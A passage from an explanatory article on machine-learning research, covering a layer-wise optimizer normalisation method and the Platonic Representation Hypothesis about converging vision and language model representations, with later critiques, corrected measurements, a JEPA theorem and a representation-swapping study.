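$$\|\Delta w\| = \max\left(s_1\|\Delta W_1\|, \dots, s_L\|\Delta W_L\|\right).$$

The factors $s_k$ depend on how the layers are connected and on "masses", which set how much each part of the network should learn. Before applying the learning rate, the program divides each layer's update by $s_k\|\Delta W_k\|$. This keeps any one layer from changing too fast and destabilizing the rest.

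In tests on small GPT-style language models and image classifiers, the best learning rate stayed roughly the same as the networks grew. The method also let the team train a GPT with a simpler optimizer that uses less memory. Each training step takes some extra time, and users still have to tune the masses on a small model first. The theory assumes the weights stay within certain limits, which the team set at the start of training but did not enforce afterwards.

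Huh worked mainly on the experiments. Bernstein started the project, and he and Tim Large developed the theory. Huh and Yang Liu made what the paper calls the "core experimental observations", and Huh helped Bernstein write Modula, the software package that applies the method. The 2024 paper proposed keeping the weights within their limits throughout training as a next step, and Bernstein and Isola's 2025 research on limiting changes in a network's output is close to that.

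## What is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, and how has it held up?

Before 2023, researchers had found that different vision models often represent pictures in similar ways, and a few studies suggested that stronger models are more alike than weaker ones. This could be because models trained on the same data learn the same quirks. That explanation would be less likely if a model trained only on pictures resembled one trained only on text.

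Quanta Magazine credits Huh with an experiment on five vision models and 11 language models of different sizes. He fed pictures from Wikipedia into the vision models and their captions into the language models, then compared the representations. As the models became more powerful, their representations became steadily more similar. Other groups had already started making such comparisons, but his result became the main evidence in the paper he wrote with Cheung, Wang and Isola.

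### The claim and the score

Huh, Cheung and colleagues argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that neural networks with different training data, goals and modalities are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. Here the shadows are pictures, text and other data, and the things outside are the world that produces them.

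The claim is about *representational alignment*, the degree to which the similarities between inputs in one model match those in another. (This is unrelated to aligning AI with human values.) On their project page, Huh and colleagues give the example of apples and oranges. If a text model and an image model are aligned, the words "apple" and "orange" should be about as similar in the text model as pictures of the two fruits are in the image model.

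To turn this into a number, they used the *mutual nearest-neighbor score*. For each of $n$ captioned pictures, a program finds the $k$ closest pictures according to the vision model, $N_{\text{img}}(i)$, and the $k$ closest captions according to the language model, $N_{\text{text}}(i)$. The score is the average share that the two lists have in common:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_{\text{img}}(i)\cap N_{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}.$$

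Suppose one picture shows a beagle on a beach, its caption is "a beagle runs along the beach", and $k$ is 3. In the vision model, the closest pictures are a collie on sand, an empty beach and a beagle indoors. In the language model, the closest captions belong to the beagle indoors, the collie on sand and a puppy in a basket. Two of the three neighbors match, so this picture scores 0.67. Huh's experiment used 1,024 pictures and $k = 10$. With those settings, two unrelated models would score about 0.01.

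### What they found

In the first experiment, the team compared 78 vision models with different designs, training goals and datasets, and grouped them by how well they did on a broad set of visual tasks. The most capable models had the most similar representations, and the weaker ones varied more.

In the Wikipedia experiment, the better a language model was at predicting text, the better it aligned with vision models. Better vision models also aligned better with language models. But the alignment score reached only 0.16, which is about 16 times chance but means that the two models share fewer than two of a picture's ten closest neighbors. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

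Some of the gap may come from captions that leave out visual details, such as whether an apple is red or green. The team used a language model to shorten long, detailed descriptions of pictures by different amounts. The more detail a description kept, the better the models aligned.

### Why models might converge

Huh and colleagues propose three causes.

1. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so models that must do more have fewer ways to differ.
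2. If there is a best representation, larger models are more likely to be able to express it and to find it in training.
3. The simplicity bias of neural networks gets stronger as they get bigger, which leaves fewer solutions for them to settle on.

For the third, they cite papers including Huh's own low-rank paper. Its experiments support the claim that deeper networks have a stronger bias, but a model can be bigger without being deeper.

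They also give a mathematical argument about an idealized world, a sequence of separate events that each modality records without losing any information. A network learns by telling pairs of observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. In the best solution, the similarity of two representations is

$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(x_a, x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c,$$

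where $P(x_a, x_b)$ is the probability that the two occur together and $c$ is a constant. If red and orange appear together four times as often as chance predicts, the first term is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. Because each modality records every event, this number is the same for pictures and for words, and so both networks end up with the same similarities. The team checked this on colors. Similarities computed from which colors occur together in photographs roughly matched both those in language models and those that people perceive.

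The four authors acknowledge that real modalities lose information. Text may not convey what a total solar eclipse is like, and it's hard to draw "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that in such cases the amount of shared information limits how closely representations can align. They also note that robotics doesn't yet show the same convergence, that specialized systems may never need a general picture of the world, and that models may be alike partly because researchers build them in similar ways and want them to resemble people.

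### What the authors expect to follow

If the hypothesis is right, scale is enough to reach the shared representation, but it may be inefficient, since some methods need far more data and computation than others. Translating between modalities should be fairly easy. Pictures should also help train language models, and text should help train vision models. Isola has pursued this last idea with other co-authors in *Better Together* (2025), which is about using unmatched data from several modalities to improve a model of just one.

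The authors also expect that larger models may hallucinate less (make fewer false statements) because they come closer to an accurate model of reality. Larger models should also exaggerate the biases in their data less, though they would still reflect them. Both predictions depend on the training data being diverse and capturing enough of the world, and the paper doesn't test either.

All four authors put their names to these views. Huh does not appear to have commented publicly on AI safety or risk on his own. Isola has done more of the public explaining, including in an invited talk at a NeurIPS workshop in December 2024.

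### Efros's objection

Efros, Huh's undergraduate adviser, objects that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contain very similar information by design. He told Quanta Magazine that most of what people see is hard to put into words, which is why they visit art museums instead of just reading the catalog. Isola agrees that the matter is far from settled, but he finds the cases where models do converge more telling than those where they may not, saying that "the endeavor of science is to find the universals."

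In April 2026, Efros's group published *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026), a direct test of alignment between modalities. They suspected that 1,024 pictures were too few, since two models may pick the same neighbor in a small collection only because nothing closer is available. With millions of pictures, the models might find good but different matches. For example, the vision model might find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

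With a standard pair of models and ten neighbors, the score fell from 0.135 on 1,024 pictures to 0.008 on 15 million. The test gets harder as the collection grows, but that explains only part of the drop, because the score between two language models or two vision models fell by at most half when the collection grew to a million examples. When Koepke and colleagues set the number of neighbors to 1% of the collection, the score between modalities hardly changed as the collection grew. So the models agree about broad categories but not fine detail. An overlap of 0.008 is still thousands of times chance, but Koepke and colleagues point out that identical representations would agree at every level of detail.

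They also checked whether the trend had continued in newer language models. It had not on tests of reasoning and knowledge, where the line fitted to the 2024 models predicted the newer models' alignment worse than guessing their average would have. The trend partly continued on two older measures closer to plain text prediction. The group kept the vision models fixed here, so they didn't test what happens when vision and language models both improve.

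Better captions closed only part of the gap. The group used an AI model to write descriptions of up to 500 words, but alignment stopped improving somewhere between 100 and 250 words. At that point, vision and language models agreed about the full ordering of similarities only 51–58% as much as two good vision models did. Both kinds of model represent fine detail consistently, but they arrange it differently. The remaining gap is probably the most serious evidence against the strong form of the hypothesis, because it suggests that missing information isn't the only obstacle to alignment.

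The disagreement has stayed friendly. Koepke and colleagues thank Isola for engaging openly with their criticism, "a rare kind of intellectual generosity".

### Correcting the measurements

Two months earlier, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) had raised another problem with alignment between modalities in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Larger models can look more similar even when they have nothing in common. Some similarity measures give wide networks higher scores by chance. Deeper models also have more chances of a lucky match, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best result.

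To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and repeated the whole procedure many times. If $\tau$ is the score that shuffled captions exceed only 5% of the time, the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right).$$

For example, a raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.125.

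Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. For a common global measure, which uses the similarities between all the inputs at once, the correlation between alignment and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the mutual nearest-neighbor score, which Huh and his co-authors had relied on, it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models are converging on which inputs are neighbors, but not on how far apart they are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, and say it "refines rather than refutes" the original.

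Koepke and colleagues accept the correction but dispute how the corrected results are interpreted. Ten neighbors out of 1,024 is about 1% of the collection, so they see the remaining "local" agreement as agreement about broad categories.

The global trend may also hold. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that the correction can remove a trend when researchers apply it to the best match over all layers. In one family of language models, it changed a correlation of 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared models at a fixed layer, either halfway through or at the end, the corrected trend kept its direction. They regard global convergence as an open question. They also argue that studies disagree partly because some use stricter tests than others. Two models can easily pass a test of shared neighbors but fail a stricter test of equal distances.

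In November 2026, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues re-examined newer language models in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*. With the short, noisy Wikipedia captions, they also found only a moderate correlation between a model's ability and its alignment with vision (0.46 across 21 models). The correlation rose to 0.66 with careful descriptions written by people, and was still 0.59 after they cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length. This suggests that the quality of the captions matters more than their length.

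Alignment also had no significant link with mathematical skill, although the 2024 paper had reported one. Alignment may mostly reflect general knowledge about the world.

Herbst and colleagues' best scores between modalities were above 0.3, about twice the 2024 figure and higher than CLIP's, even though CLIP was trained on matched pairs. Two models of the same modality reached about 0.5. These results are good evidence against the claim that the trend has stopped. They don't resolve the objection about fine detail, because the team also used 1,024 pictures and ten neighbors.

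### A theorem with conditions

In October 2026 Randall Balestriero and LeCun proved a version of the hypothesis for joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). These networks are trained to give similar representations to two views of the same thing, such as two captions of one picture. Another part of the training objective stops all the representations from becoming identical. The theorem covers alignment between any number of modalities.

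It has three main conditions. Each modality must capture the full state of the world, the pairs of views must connect the same states in every modality, and training must have only one best solution, apart from rotations. Separately trained networks then learn the same representation up to a rotation. The short proof relies on the fact that if pictures and text both capture the full state, they contain the same information, so both networks are trained on the same problem.

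The first condition is close to the one in the 2024 argument, and Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that real captions don't meet it. In *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, Li (2026) adds that if both views always show exactly the same state, the third condition almost always fails too, because many unrelated solutions are then equally good. The theorem is correct under its conditions, but it doesn't directly explain results on real data.

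Those results are still striking. A JEPA for text with 109 million weights scored 0.184 on the Wikipedia benchmark, compared with 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, a language model about 660 times larger. In another comparison on the same texts, ordinary next-word training needed 42 times as many samples to reach about the same alignment. This fits the 2024 paper's remark that scale may be sufficient but inefficient. Although the small model was never shown a picture, it had some help from them, because it learned from groups of three texts about the same web image, two of them written by an image-captioning program.

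### Swapping representations between language models

Similar representations aren't necessarily interchangeable. *Plato's Key* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study, tested whether one language model can use another's representations. It covered only language models, so it can't settle the dispute over vision and text.

They give a language model the prompt "The capital of Germany is", which it would normally complete with "Berlin". They then take a second model's representation of "France", rotate and rescale it, and put it in place of the first model's representation of "Germany". If the swap works, the answer changes to "Paris". They compute the rotation with a simple formula from fewer than 5,000 facts that both models can recall, without training either model further.

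Across 20 pairings of 12 models, the swap worked a median of 41% of the time. It worked 55% of the time with the first model's own representation of "France", so 55% is a more realistic ceiling than 100%. Random and shuffled rotations worked at most 2.2% of the time. More flexible mappings rarely did better than a rotation, and a rotation that kept only 256 dimensions from each model retained a median of 74% of the full rotation's accuracy.

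This is stronger evidence than a similarity score, because the second model's representation changes what the first one does. But the test covers only simple facts that both models already recall. Language models also learn from much of the same text, so they might share this structure because of their data. Huh's comparison of pictures and captions was meant to rule out that explanation.
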